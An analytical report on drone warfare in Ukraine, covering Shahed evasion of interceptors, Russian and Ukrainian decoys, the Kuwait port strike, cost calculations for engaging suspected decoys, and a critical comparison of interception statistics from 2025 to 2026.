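Some Shaheds certainly had a human pilot. CSIS dates the first mesh radios on Gerans to the summer of 2025. These radios relay signals between drones, so an operator in Russia can receive video and send commands through a chain of aircraft. By early 2026 drones of every Geran series carried them. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026), the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat refers to recorded cases in which an operator steered a Shahed towards cars or gun crews. The same month, Beskrestnov reported that a guided Shahed had killed a gun crew while the crew was firing at another Shahed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones hunt air defense crews in new tactic, Ukrainian official says* (2026).

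A radio on board does not prove that anyone was steering the drone, since it may only have been relaying signals. Remote control also has a limited range, which in spring 2026 Beskrestnov put at Kyiv from the north and at Dnipro, Odesa and Mykolaiv from the south. Within that range, someone watching the interceptor on a screen may be steering a Shahed that dodges it. In that case two pilots are manoeuvring against each other, so the escape gives no evidence about how a trained tracker copes with a turn.

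#### Whether the manoeuvres work

The commanders' remark about tricking algorithms is the most relevant to learned perception. They were discussing Merops, an interceptor from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A pilot guides it to within sight of the target, and it then attacks by itself. The commanders said Russian operators first noticed that it attacked from below, where the target stood out against the sky, and responded by flying their Shaheds lower. The scheduled turns came later. DroneXL's *Ukraine Is Scaling Up Interceptor Drones* (2026) gives almost the same account, but it draws on The Economist's reporting and seems to add no witnesses of its own.

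The commanders did not say which part of the software the turns were meant to disrupt. It could have been the neural network that recognises the target in the image, or the ordinary calculation that predicts where the target will be.

The evasion technology, whatever it was, may have worked only briefly. In LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026), Oleksandr, who runs a crew-training project for the Ukrainian charity Dignitas, says that it appeared on Shaheds in July and August 2025 and that the Merops engineers found a solution in two weeks. He also says that the best Merops crew of 2026 destroyed 32 targets in one shift with 34 interceptors. That would be hard to do if the Shaheds' turns still regularly broke the interceptors' lock. But his charity trains crews on Merops and keeps its details secret at the manufacturer's request, so outsiders can't check the problem or the solution.

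A record shift also doesn't show how crews usually perform. Pavlo Yelizarov, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said in spring 2026 that 170 interceptor crews had not shot down a single Shahed in a year, UNIAN reported. He linked this to an old habit of being content if a drone flew on without hitting one's own region. Accounts from successful crews therefore leave out many crews whose failures may have had nothing to do with Russian evasion.

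Interceptor crews mostly attribute their misses to difficulty finding the target. Luka, a soldier training on Merops, told LB.ua that the programs showing a drone's path can be off by a kilometre. With his unit's earlier interceptors, the pilot could pick out the target only from about 200 metres. The pilot might therefore have to search 25 patches of sky, each 200 metres in radius, in the few minutes before the Shahed left the area.

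Weather makes the search harder still. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) draws on interviews with a dozen officials, manufacturers and soldiers. One of them, a crew commander named Borys, recalled a night when his crew made ten launches without finding a Shahed. One night in March 2026, the crew abandoned its mission because fog left nothing visible through the interceptors' cameras. Oleksandr thinks no camera has yet coped with bad weather. An instructor at the same training site disagreed and said he had flown in hail, heavy snow and fog, but he was steering by hand, with an interceptor that had no automatic target acquisition.

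### Gun crews near Kyiv

Crews on the ground face the same problem with less time. The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) is based on two days that journalists spent in October 2026 with soldiers of the 112th Territorial Defence Brigade outside Kyiv. One of the brigade's mobile fire groups has three men, a truck-mounted heavy machine gun, a targeting device and thermal-imaging equipment.

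A command post sends the group a drone's direction, altitude and distance. The soldiers then have to find it with their own equipment, allowing for error in the reported position. Low cloud can hide it from the thermal sight. They may fire only within a set sector, to avoid hitting civilians or friendly aircraft. The gunner then judges how far ahead of the drone to aim, which a soldier named Volodymyr called harder than the shooting.

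Volodymyr said he has five seconds to engage a target, although, judging by geometry alone, a slow drone passing overhead would stay within a gun's range for about a minute. Search time, cloud and the limits of the firing sector probably account for much of the difference. Volodymyr did not say what kind of drone he meant, and a faster one would leave less time. A soldier who fires shoulder-launched missiles said some targets cross his area in as little as 20 seconds.

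A drone can cause all these difficulties simply by arriving at night, in cloud, or at a speed or height that leaves the crew too little time. Low flight can help the gunners. Denys, an instructor who once served on a machine gun, told LB.ua that mobile teams in Chernihiv region used to have a fairly good interception rate because conventional Shaheds came in low. Russia now also sends jet-powered drones at altitudes of five to six kilometres, where the machine guns cannot reach them.

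The soldiers near Kyiv also described drones that changed course and manoeuvred when interceptors approached. This supports what Beskrestnov reported six months earlier, and it comes from different people. But like him, they could not tell why the drones turned, and operators could redirect some of the newer Gerans over Kyiv by live video.

One air-defence officer believed that Russian forces send small groups of drones to probe the defences, study which ones get through and plan a mass attack along the routes that worked. He was describing a hypothetical raid of 15 drones, so he was interpreting a pattern rather than reporting a particular event. If he is right, Russia can find weak points in the defence without knowing why any single drone survived.

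### Port Shuaiba

A drone can reach its target without having evaded anything. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone struck an American command post at the commercial port of Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. The U.S. defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it a "squirter", meaning one that gets through the defences.

Army survivors of a deadly attack at a port in Kuwait disputed the Pentagon's account. One anonymous soldier described the site's drone defence as "none" (CBS News, *Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account*, 2026). Two military sources told CBS that no American system at the port could intercept drones and that requests for more help had gone unmet (IBTimes UK, *Six US Service Members Killed in Kuwait After Hegseth Allegedly Overrode Warnings*, 2026).

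The Army's own investigation report contains two unreconciled accounts of the air defences. AP's *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the report, which is heavily redacted and nearly 400 pages long. The Army states in it that radar did not detect the drone, that no alarm sounded, and that all American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. A soldier states in the same report that he knew of no air defence at the port. AP had earlier found that the only American air support for the site was a missile-defence battery near the main base, and that the battery was poorly equipped to shoot down Iranian drones. The base is more than ten miles away, according to AP's *U.S. soldiers killed in Iranian drone strike on operations center*.

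An unnamed official nevertheless told reporters that the drone had evaded defence systems, according to AP's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. Both this and the survivors' account could be true. A radar some miles away might miss a low drone because it was below the horizon, and if nobody at the port had a sensor or weapon meant for drones, nothing else would have detected or stopped it. The published parts of the investigation do not establish where the nearest suitable radar was or how low it could detect a target. Without those facts, nobody can use the strike as an example of a drone defeating an automated defence.

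## What factories and wreckage reveal about decoys and signatures

An air-defence crew sees a drone from outside, usually at night and for a few minutes at most. People who know the factory, or who take apart a drone that fell without exploding, can say what was inside it. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation published in November 2024, drew on both kinds of source. It takes its title from the code name Russia reportedly gave to a late-2022 plan to launch armed drones among dozens of unarmed ones that look the same on radar. Ukrainian crews would have to decide within seconds whether to use ammunition on what one source called "essentially a foam toy". A factory in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, began producing the decoys in 2024. It also builds armed Shaheds.

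That source, an anonymous person familiar with Russian drone production, supplied most of the detail about the plan. Beskrestnov, the electronic warfare specialist, agreed that decoys made up more than half of the drones then attacking Ukraine. Reporters also saw fragments in a Ukrainian military laboratory, and a soldier with the call sign Rosmaryn told them of a downed drone stuffed with rags and foam. The best-supported part of the story is the decoys' purpose, which is to make the enemy waste ammunition before the armed drones arrive. The Russian outlet Izvestia had described it in much the same way a few weeks earlier.

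The production figures are weaker. The anonymous source put the factory's output at about 40 unarmed drones and 10 armed ones a day, which would make decoys 80 per cent of the total. The agency's companion article, *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, puts the share at up to 75 per cent. Ten armed drones a day is also only about 300 a month. Russia launched at least 1,889 drones in October 2024, so if slightly more than half were decoys, roughly 900 were armed. Older stock or another factory could have filled the gap. Bondar and Errera (2026), in the CSIS study of the Geran, describe parallel factories with competing designs. These figures are for autumn 2024, and the mix has changed since.

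The agency also calculated from Ukrainian military briefings that fewer than 6 per cent of drones since late July had hit a discernible target. Decoys lower that figure because most had no warhead. If half the drones were decoys, up to 12 per cent of the armed ones hit a target.

According to the investigation, radar could not distinguish the decoys from the armed drones. Ihnat, the air force spokesman, said that to his crews each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. Rosmaryn said that soldiers on the ground could not tell them apart either, because the difference was inside the drone. Cameras and microphones would probably do little better at separating loaded and empty drones of the same model, since they also record only the outside. A purpose-built decoy is easier to identify in principle, because it is usually smaller than a Shahed and imitates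 it mainly on radar, so its shape or engine sound might give it away. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told CEPA (2025) that machine learning could eventually separate the two by size, motor sound and flight pattern.

None of the agency's witnesses described a test of such software. Their testimony is good evidence about what Ukrainian radar crews could do in 2024, but it includes no error rate for a trained classifier. A military that had learned to pick out decoys would also have good reason to keep that secret.

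### Decoys that carry warheads

Ukrainian reports mention two Russian decoys more than any others, the Gerbera and the Parodiya ("parody"). The Parodiya has stayed close to the original plan. Ukrainian military intelligence says it carries no warhead and is smaller and cheaper than a Geran but returns a similar radar echo (Konyk, 2026, *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast*). Serhii Kuzan, a former adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, told CEPA that some Russian decoys imitate cruise missiles instead, so different decoys may be meant to resemble different weapons.

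After a pause of several months, dozens of Parodiyas flew over Kyiv region on 2 May 2026. Beskrestnov published a plot that showed them circling. A single radar echo can't show this, but a program that follows a track for several minutes could use it to help identify decoys. However, Ihnat has described attack drones that keep changing route at more than two kilometres' altitude before they dive, according to The Kyiv Independent. A classifier that relied on the path would sometimes mistake these drones for decoys.

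The Gerbera has changed much more, and decoys and weapons were never clearly distinct. In July 2024, two or three weeks after Russia began using cheap new drones of this kind, a Ukrainian intelligence spokesman said that one type carried a camera and sent back pictures of gun crews' positions. Another type was a decoy with "no explosive charge or only a small one", according to Reuters' *Russia's innovative drone tactics target Ukraine's air defences* (2024). By that November, Ukraine's intelligence service had taken a Gerbera apart and concluded that it could carry a warhead, locate air defences and record other drones' strikes, as Romanenko (2024) reported in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence unveils "unboxing" of Russian Gerbera drone*.

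These early claims all came from Ukraine, which has an interest in making every Russian drone look dangerous. Neighbouring countries later found explosives themselves. A drone that entered Lithuania from Belarus in July 2025 carried two kilograms of explosive, compared with up to 50 in a Shahed, an air force officer said in LRT's *Explosive device found in drone from Belarus that crashed in Lithuania* (2025). Prosecutors first thought it might be a Gerbera. Investigators later confirmed this and concluded that it had been bound for Ukraine, where jamming threw it off course, according to LRT (2026).

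On 14 September 2026 the Polish army recovered a larger version, the Gerbera-2, from the Baltic near the beach at Rusinowo. Polish prosecutors said it carried a fragmentation warhead with a detonator, according to Gândul's *Dronă rusească cu focos exploziv, descoperită pe o plajă din Polonia* ("Russian drone with explosive warhead found on a beach in Poland"). Ukraine's intelligence service cited the find as a sign that Russia may use the drone beyond Ukraine, but the Polish prosecutors had not established its mission or launch site. A Polish military spokesman thought it had most likely drifted in from international waters.

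The new model is plainly an attack drone. Ukrainian intelligence says it has a range of 1,200 kilometres and a 25-kilogram warhead, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. The warhead figure is the Russian specification, but the Gerbera-2 that Ukrainian specialists examined had a 10-kilogram warhead and some additional incendiary material (UNN's *Russia is using new "Gerbera" with extended range*).

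Other Gerberas have served as transport. *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* (Litnarovych (2026)) reports that in February 2026 Beskrestnov showed wreckage with a mount for a small FPV drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Searchers never found the small drone, so nobody outside Russia knows whether it was meant for reconnaissance or attack. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, nevertheless concluded that Russian forces had begun to use Gerberas as carriers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Gerbera drones take new role as drone carriers, ISW says* (2026). Beskrestnov has also listed other uses, including relaying radio signals for Shaheds and scattering leaflets (RBC-Ukraine (2026)).

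In March 2026 Beskrestnov said Russian forces were also using decoys on armed drones, fitting Shaheds with dummy air-to-air missiles to scare off Ukrainian aircraft and draw interceptor crews towards them. Ukraine had identified a Shahed with a real missile the year before, according to Adevărul's *Shahed-uri momeală prin care Rusia încearcă să păcălească apărarea ucraineană* ("Decoy Shaheds with which Russia tries to fool Ukraine's defence"). In Ukrinform's report on an exhibition of downed drones in Kyiv (2026), Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba, who studies captured weapons for the Ukrainian military, confirmed that specialists had recorded both real missiles and an imitation on Gerans. A classifier that correctly identified such a drone as a Geran would still not show a pilot whether its missile was real.

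Wreckage is better at proving that a configuration exists than at showing how common it is. A warhead that detonates destroys much of the drone around it, so investigators are more likely to recover intact drones that were empty or failed to explode. A count of recovered Gerberas would therefore probably understate the armed share. A mount or a camera also doesn't show whether the arrangement worked. According to Bondar and Errera, Russia tries modifications in combat, then standardises the useful ones and drops the rest within weeks, so whether Russia keeps a modification is an indirect test of its usefulness. By that measure the armed Gerbera succeeded, since Russia enlarged it. But it may have succeeded because it was cheap to build, not because it deceived anyone.

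### Ukraine's decoys against Russian defences

Ukraine uses the same method against Russia. Casper, a commander in Ukraine's long-range drone forces, told CEPA that decoys open a corridor across the front line, where Russian air defence is densest. Ukraine's long-range strike drones cost about $200,000 each, and some decoys cost only a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 apiece, 40 decoys cost as much as one strike drone. Ukraine has a stronger incentive to use decoys than Russia does, since an armed Shahed cost an estimated $50,000 in 2024, only five times as much as the cheapest Russian decoys, at about $10,000.

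A Ukrainian military intelligence commander with the call sign Vector told CNN in May 2026 that his side had sent hundreds of decoys, and that "some are empty, some carry a combat load." Other Ukrainian decoys have jet engines and appear on radar as missiles. London Loves Business' *Ukraine unveils drone swarm tactics as Russia's air defences come under strain* (2026) and *CNN показал базу запуска дальнобойных дронов ВСУ* ("CNN showed a launch base for Ukraine's long-range drones"), from the Russian outlet RBC, both relay the same broadcast, so they count as one source. The Russian side published a photograph of a decoy said to have taken part in an attack on an oil facility in Crimea. Commentators thought it was smaller than an attack drone and had a radar reflector inside (Online.ua's *Ukraine has gained a new trump card in the war against Russia*), but the photograph gave no reliable sense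 of scale.

These accounts are better evidence of what Ukraine intends than testimony from the defenders could be, but they provide much less evidence of results. Neither side has shown how many missiles Russia fired at decoys, or how many strike drones got through because of them.

### Black paint and a reported radar absorber

Decoys have an exaggerated signature, but an attacker can also reduce the signature of the armed drone. On the night of 25 November 2023 Russia launched 75 Shaheds, mainly at Kyiv, and some of the wreckage was black instead of the usual light grey. Ihnat said on television that the drones contained radar-absorbing carbon and that the black colour would make them harder for mobile gun teams to spot by eye, as quoted in Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Employ Stealth Tactics* (2023).

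The Kyiv Scientific Research Institute of Forensic Expertise received wreckage from the same attack. Its director, Oleksandr Ruvin, said in UNN's *Experts of the Kyiv Scientific Research Institute of Forensic Expertise* that the preliminary inspection showed a change of colour, probably applied by hand, and no special coating or new production technology. He said the institute had seen only the first samples and that laboratory tests would follow. The inspection therefore does not rule out a radar-absorbing material on other drones from that night. However, Ruvin's team examined the parts directly, and Ihnat did not say how the air force had identified the carbon.

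Neither of them reported a measured effect. Measuring one would have required comparing the radar echoes of black and grey drones, or the distances at which crews found each. Ukraine shot down 74 of the 75 drones, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia deploys carbon-coated Shahed drones in nighttime attack on Ukraine* took this to mean that the new finish was largely ineffective. The conclusion is reasonable, but crews may have found the black drones later and still had time to shoot them down. The figure also doesn't separate black drones from any grey ones.

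Radar range varies with the fourth root of the echo, so a material that halved the echo would shorten the range by only 16 per cent. Black paint could matter more against a gun crew with a searchlight, and presumably less against one with a thermal imager.

### Why defenders fire at nearly everything

If about half the drones in a raid are decoys, a classifier that recognised them ought to save a great deal of ammunition. A short calculation shows why crews might sensibly ignore it. All the inputs are illustrative, though two of them are close to reported figures. Suppose that 60 per cent of the drones are armed, which is the share Ihnat gave for one period. The classifier recognises 95 per cent of armed drones and 90 per cent of decoys. In a raid of 100 drones it produces these labels:

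| | Labelled armed | Labelled decoy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Decoys | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

Of the 39 drones the classifier labels as decoys, three (7.7 per cent) are armed. Suppose also that an armed drone does $1 million of damage if nobody stops it, and that an interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Holding fire on a drone labelled as a decoy then adds 0.077 × 0.8 × $1 million, or about $61,500, in expected damage. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost $1,000 to $2,000 each, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026), so firing prevents expected damage worth at least 30 times the interceptor's price. Holding fire on all 39 drones would save at most $78,000 in interceptors and add about $2.4 million in expected damage.

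At $2,000 per interceptor, holding fire on drones labelled as decoys saves money only if fewer than one in 400 of them is armed. With the same mix of armed drones and decoys, the classifier would have to miss only about 0.15 per cent of armed drones, down from 5 per cent.

Even perfect recognition of a drone's model might not be enough, because investigators have found small explosive charges inside some Gerberas. If one decoy in ten carries a charge that does $100,000 of damage, leaving a correctly identified decoy alone costs an expected $8,000, still several times the price of an interceptor. The Gerbera-2 adds to the problem for a classifier trained on earlier wreckage. Suppose ten of the 60 armed drones are of this type, the classifier labels all ten as decoys because they resemble the old Gerbera, and each does half as much damage as a Shahed. The cost of holding fire then roughly doubles,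 to about $124,000 per drone.

The answer is also fairly robust to the damage assumptions. Many armed drones crash, go astray or are brought down by jamming without any interceptor. Even if only one in four would have done its $1 million of damage if not intercepted, holding fire still costs about $15,400. The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of firing, however. Firing reveals the crew's position to any nearby camera drone, and in towns the falling debris can do harm.

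#### When interceptors are scarce

So far each drone has had its own interceptor. That is often untrue, and what a crew gives up by firing is then the best other use of the interceptor, which can be worth far more than its price. In the same raid, one interceptor prevents the following expected damage:

| Use of one interceptor | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|
| First shot at a drone labelled armed | $747,500 |
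| Second shot at the same drone, fired without waiting to see the result | $149,500 |
| First shot at a drone labelled decoy | $61,500 |
| Third shot at a drone labelled armed | $29,900 |

A crew with 61 interceptors should therefore fire only at the drones labelled armed. This stops about 46 of the 60 armed drones, compared with 29 if the crew picks targets at random. The classifier did not justify holding fire in the earlier case, but here it prevents more than $16 million of damage.

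Crews should leave the supposed decoys until last even when they have enough interceptors for every drone. With 100 interceptors, firing one at each target stops 48 armed drones on average. Firing only at drones labelled armed, and using the 39 spare interceptors for second shots, stops about 51. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) analyses the simpler case of identical threats, where one natural strategy is to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible, and points to older work that allows for decoys and feedback. Crews with feedback, who can see whether the first shot worked, need about 76 interceptors on average to deal with every drone labelled armed, and should then start on the rest. Crews who must fire everything at once would need 122.

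Crews can be short of time and reach as well as ammunition, especially against jet-powered drones. Ihnat said that Russia launched more than 4,000 of them in October 2026, compared with 4,740 propeller-driven ones. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the newer jets use speed and altitude to evade the cheap interceptors that Ukraine relies on. Defence24 puts the interceptors' success rate against jets at roughly 10 per cent of launches, which probably means launches of Russian drones rather than of interceptors. If each interceptor also had a 10 per cent chance of success, holding fire on a supposed decoy would cost about $7,700. Launching an interceptor would still be worth the money, but a crew should shoot at any other targets first.

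Expensive missiles reverse the answer. An American general quoted by CEPA spoke of $2 million missiles used against $10,000 drones. At that price and with the same 80 per cent chance, a drone labelled as a decoy would have to threaten about $32.5 million of damage before a missile was worth firing. Some power stations would meet that threshold, but a calculation of this kind can't settle whether to fire when the drone is heading for a block of flats. Ihnat said in February 2025 that the decoys were meant to draw out such missiles, according to *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025).

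Researchers have begun to train software to choose which drones to intercept. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) simulates a defence with too few weapons to protect everything, in which the software assigns weapons to drones according to the value of what each drone threatens and the size of its charge. The simulated attackers follow paths computed in advance and do not adapt. Russia has adapted by changing how much its cheap drones carry, which is one of the quantities such software would need to estimate.

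Whether decoys are worth building also depends on how many targets the defence can engage. At 2024 prices, the Alabuga factory's reported daily output of 40 decoys and 10 armed drones cost about $900,000, enough to build 18 armed drones instead. If the defence can engage only 25 targets and cannot tell decoys from armed drones, an average of six armed drones get through from the mixed group, compared with between three and four from the all-armed group. If the defence can engage all 50, only two get through from the mixed group, and the money is better spent on armed drones. Ukraine's interceptor drones brought down more than 33,000 Russian drones of all types in March 2026, according to Defence24, so Ukraine can probably engage every target more often than before. That would give Russia a reason to put warheads in its decoys, though no Russian source has explained the change.

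## What strike statistics show

If decoys have lost value because Ukraine can now engage most of the drones that arrive, the change should appear in the number of drones Ukraine stops. Its air force publishes that number every morning, along with the number Russia launched. The counts cover more than 100,000 drones since 2022, enough to reveal trends that no single crew could notice, but they don't explain why each flight ended as it did.

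### How the air force counts

The count for 29 November 2026 was typical. *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (UA.News, 2026) reports that, according to the air force, 140 drones had been launched since the previous evening, 93 of them jet-powered, and Ukrainian forces had shot down or neutralised 101 by 7.30 a.m. Drones had hit 27 places, and debris had fallen on 13 more. The figures were provisional because several drones were still in the air. "Neutralised" here means jammed, so an interception rate covers electronic warfare as well as guns, missiles and interceptor drones.

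For part of the war, the air force also listed drones that disappeared. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025), from a Washington research group, sorts that spring's launches into four outcomes: intercepted, struck a target, "lost", and flew back to Russia or Belarus. Jamming may have sent a lost drone off course, its engine may have failed, or it may have been a decoy that ran out of fuel. According to the Kyiv Independent, many decoys were recorded as "Lost/Fell".

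The category of drones that did not reach their targets seems to have disappeared from the data in the summer of 2025. Rázusová (2026), in *UAV Saturation and Air Defense Adaptation*, a study from Slovakia's Armed Forces Academy, lists the ten largest raids up to April 2026. On 8 July 2025 Ukraine destroyed 322 of 782 drones, and another 423 did not reach their targets. Three nights later it destroyed 319, and another 258 did not reach their targets. The other eight raids all took place from 27 August 2025 onwards, and for each of them the number that did not reach their targets is given as zero. Ukraine did not give up jamming that August, so either the air force or the compiler of the public dataset probably began to count both outcomes together. The share of drones destroyed rose from 68 per cent in 2025 to 88 per cent in early 2026, which Rázusová interprets as a rebound, but the share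 that were either destroyed or failed to arrive rose only from 86 to 88 per cent.

Most analysts start from these reports, so agreement among analysts does little to confirm the reports' accuracy. Russia's defence ministry publishes even less. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, a newsletter compiling both sides' figures, reports the ministry's total of 15,848 Ukrainian drones destroyed in November 2026. The ministry gave no figures for launches or hits, so nobody can calculate a rate from its data. Owl Insight considers the ministry's figures heavily manipulated, because people keep posting videos of damaged targets.

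### One month, counted twice

Two detailed analyses of December 2025 both give 5,131 launches, because both added up the same nightly reports. Anokhin (2026) wrote *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* for the Institute for Science and International Security. The data analyst Marcus Welsch wrote *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII* for a monthly newsletter that the Kyiv Dialogue publishes with a German political foundation.

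Anokhin counts 3,065 of these as strike drones, which leaves 2,066 decoys, or 40 per cent. Welsch gives 38 per cent, about 1,950. The difference is fewer than four drones a night, which is less than the rounding in the source. The air force tends to round the number of armed drones in a large raid to a figure like 300 or 400, and it began publishing this number only in September 2025. For January to August, Anokhin assumes that 59 per cent of each month's drones were armed, so the figures for those months cannot show any change in the decoy share.

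The two differ more on how many drones got through. Anokhin counts 886 hits and treats the other 4,245 drones as intercepted, regardless of what happened to them. Welsch counts 987 drones that Ukraine failed to intercept. Many of the extra 101 probably missed, because Welsch also notes that 130 of the 1,052 drones and missiles that got past the defences that month missed their targets. The interception rate is 83 per cent by Anokhin's count and 81 per cent by Welsch's.

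The choice of denominator makes a larger difference. The 886 hits are 17 per cent of all launches but 29 per cent of the armed drones. The higher figure is more relevant to damage, but it assumes that strike drones made every hit, and some Gerberas also carry explosives.

### From 98 per cent to 82

Ukraine's interception rate fell through 2025, recovered by the spring of 2026 and fell again that summer. Re: Russia (2025), citing the Shahed Tracker project, reports that the rate stayed between 94 and 97 per cent from August 2024 to February 2025 and was 82 per cent that May. Welsch reports a fall from 98 per cent in February to 80 per cent in October. Over the same period, the number of drones that got past the defences rose from 90 a month to more than 1,000.

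By May 2026, Ukraine had more than recovered the loss. OBOZ.UA's *Росія намагається протиснути Київ каталізацією терору* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's analysis of the month's attacks, puts the rate for May at 94 per cent of a record 8,150 drones. *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026), an opinion article by an analyst at a Ukrainian charity, gives 90 to 95 per cent against propeller-driven Shaheds.

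Meduza's *Why Russia’s jet-powered ‘Geran’ drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) gives a higher interception rate, 95 to 98 per cent, for propeller drones in the winter of 2026. In Rázusová's data, the rate for all drones from January to 4 April was 88 per cent, and jets were still too rare to account for the difference. The higher figure may describe good nights or well-defended places such as Kyiv, where officials claimed 95 per cent even in July 2025, when the national rate was lower.

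#### The jets

Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). It launched about 800 in four days at the end of August. By Moskalenko's figures, the older Shaheds fly at up to 200 kilometres an hour and the jet-powered ones at more than 800. At 800 kilometres an hour, a drone passing directly over a gun that reaches 1.5 kilometres is within range for about 13 seconds.

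Interception rates against the jets were much lower. In late October the Ukrainian General Staff put the rate against the Geran-4 at nearly 60 per cent over three months, and at 80 per cent in some attacks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. It gave no figure for the faster Geran-5. According to OBOZ.UA, the air force has listed the Geran-5 sometimes as a missile and sometimes as a drone. When it is listed as a missile, the drone statistics leave out one of the hardest targets to intercept.

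#### Three rates for one month

The figures for October 2026 depend heavily on the counting rules. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) covers only Shahed-type attack drones. The air force count, in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), also includes Gerberas and Parodiyas. The air force count gives only the drones stopped, but the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat gave approximate launch figures on television, as 24 Kanal reported.

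| Count | What it includes | Launched | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces of Ukraine | Shahed-type attack drones | 6,473 | 4,859 | 75% |
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, with Ihnat's launches | Attack drones, Gerberas and decoys | about 8,700 | 7,143 | 82% |
| OBOZ.UA | Attack drones and decoys | 6,076 | 5,294 | 87% |

The headline figure of more than 8,000 targets is larger than any of these because it also includes missiles and reconnaissance drones. OBOZ.UA does not explain its lower launch total. Owl Insight's October total is similar, at just under 6,000, and covers night-time attacks. Since August Russia has also attacked by day, so a total based only on overnight reports would miss a growing share of the attacks.

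Subtracting the first row of the table from the second leaves about 2,200 Gerberas and decoys launched and about 2,300 stopped. The two numbers can't both be right, but they suggest that Ukraine counts nearly every cheap drone as stopped, perhaps including many that fell by themselves. On these figures, cheap drones made up about a quarter of launches, down from 40 per cent in December 2025.

#### The latest figures

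Owl Insight's compilation for November 2026 lists 6,421 drones launched and 5,284 downed, or 82 per cent. Ukraine downed 73 per cent of the jet-powered drones and 89 per cent of the others. For 22 to 28 November, the General Staff reported that Ukraine had downed 77 per cent of 1,126 jet-powered drones and 91 per cent of the others, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. In the latest week, 28 November to 4 December, Russia launched more than 1,750 drones, over two thirds of them jet-powered, and Ukraine stopped about 82 per cent, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили близько 82 російських дронів* (2026).

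| Period | All drones | Propeller-driven and decoys | Jet-powered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 98% | | | Welsch |
| October 2025 | 80% | | | Welsch |
| 1 January to 4 April 2026 | 88% | | | Rázusová |
| May 2026 | 94% | | | OBOZ.UA |
| October 2026 | 82% | about 94% | about 67% | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, with Ihnat's launches |
| November 2026 | 82% | 89% | 73% | Owl Insight |
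| 22 to 28 November 2026 | 83% | 91% | 77% | UA.News |
| 28 November to 4 December 2026 | 82% | | | LB.ua |

The overall rate barely moved between October and December because crews got much better at stopping jets while jets became a larger share of launches. Jets made up a little under half of launches in October and nearly 60 per cent in the last full week of November. If crews had still been stopping only 67 per cent of jets that week, the overall rate would have been about 77 per cent instead of 83.

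More drones can also get through while the interception rate holds steady. Ukraine stopped 80 per cent of Russian drones in October 2025 and 82 per cent in October 2026. Russia launched far more in the second month, so the number that got through rose from just over 1,000 to about 1,600.

### Whether large raids get more drones through

In theory, a defence with a fixed number of guns and crews should stop a smaller share of a larger raid. Three analyses have compared raid size with results, and their findings conflict.

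CSIS's *The New Salvo War* (2025) examined 157 large combined attacks since September 2022. Their average size rose from about 100 drones and missiles in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of Shaheds that hit their targets rose from under 10 per cent to about 20 per cent. CSIS attributes the rise to larger numbers, overlapping flight paths, staggered timing and higher altitude. But other conditions changed too, including the drones' navigation and Ukraine's stock of missiles, so comparing early and late attacks cannot isolate the effect of size.

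Anokhin compared raids within a single month, which removes much of that problem, and found the opposite pattern. In December 2025 Russia launched four combined mass attacks, in which about 2,270 drones scored 172 hits, a rate of 7.6 per cent. On the month's other nights, about 2,860 drones scored the remaining 714 hits, a rate of 25 per cent. Mass raids contain more decoys, but that explains little of the gap, because the rates for armed drones alone are roughly 14 and 40 per cent.

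Geography probably explains much more. Anokhin observes that the mass raids flew deep into Ukraine, while many smaller ones struck places near the border or the front, such as Kharkiv, Sumy and Odesa, where a drone spends little time within reach of the defences. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026), which Welsch co-wrote, supports this by counting the days each month on which a region reported any damage, a measure that does not depend on interception claims. The typical front-line region went from 2 such days a month in 2023 to 12 in 2025, while the typical rear region went only from 2 to 3. A day with one damaged building counts the same as a day with fifty, so the measure shows where and how often drones get through, but not how many.

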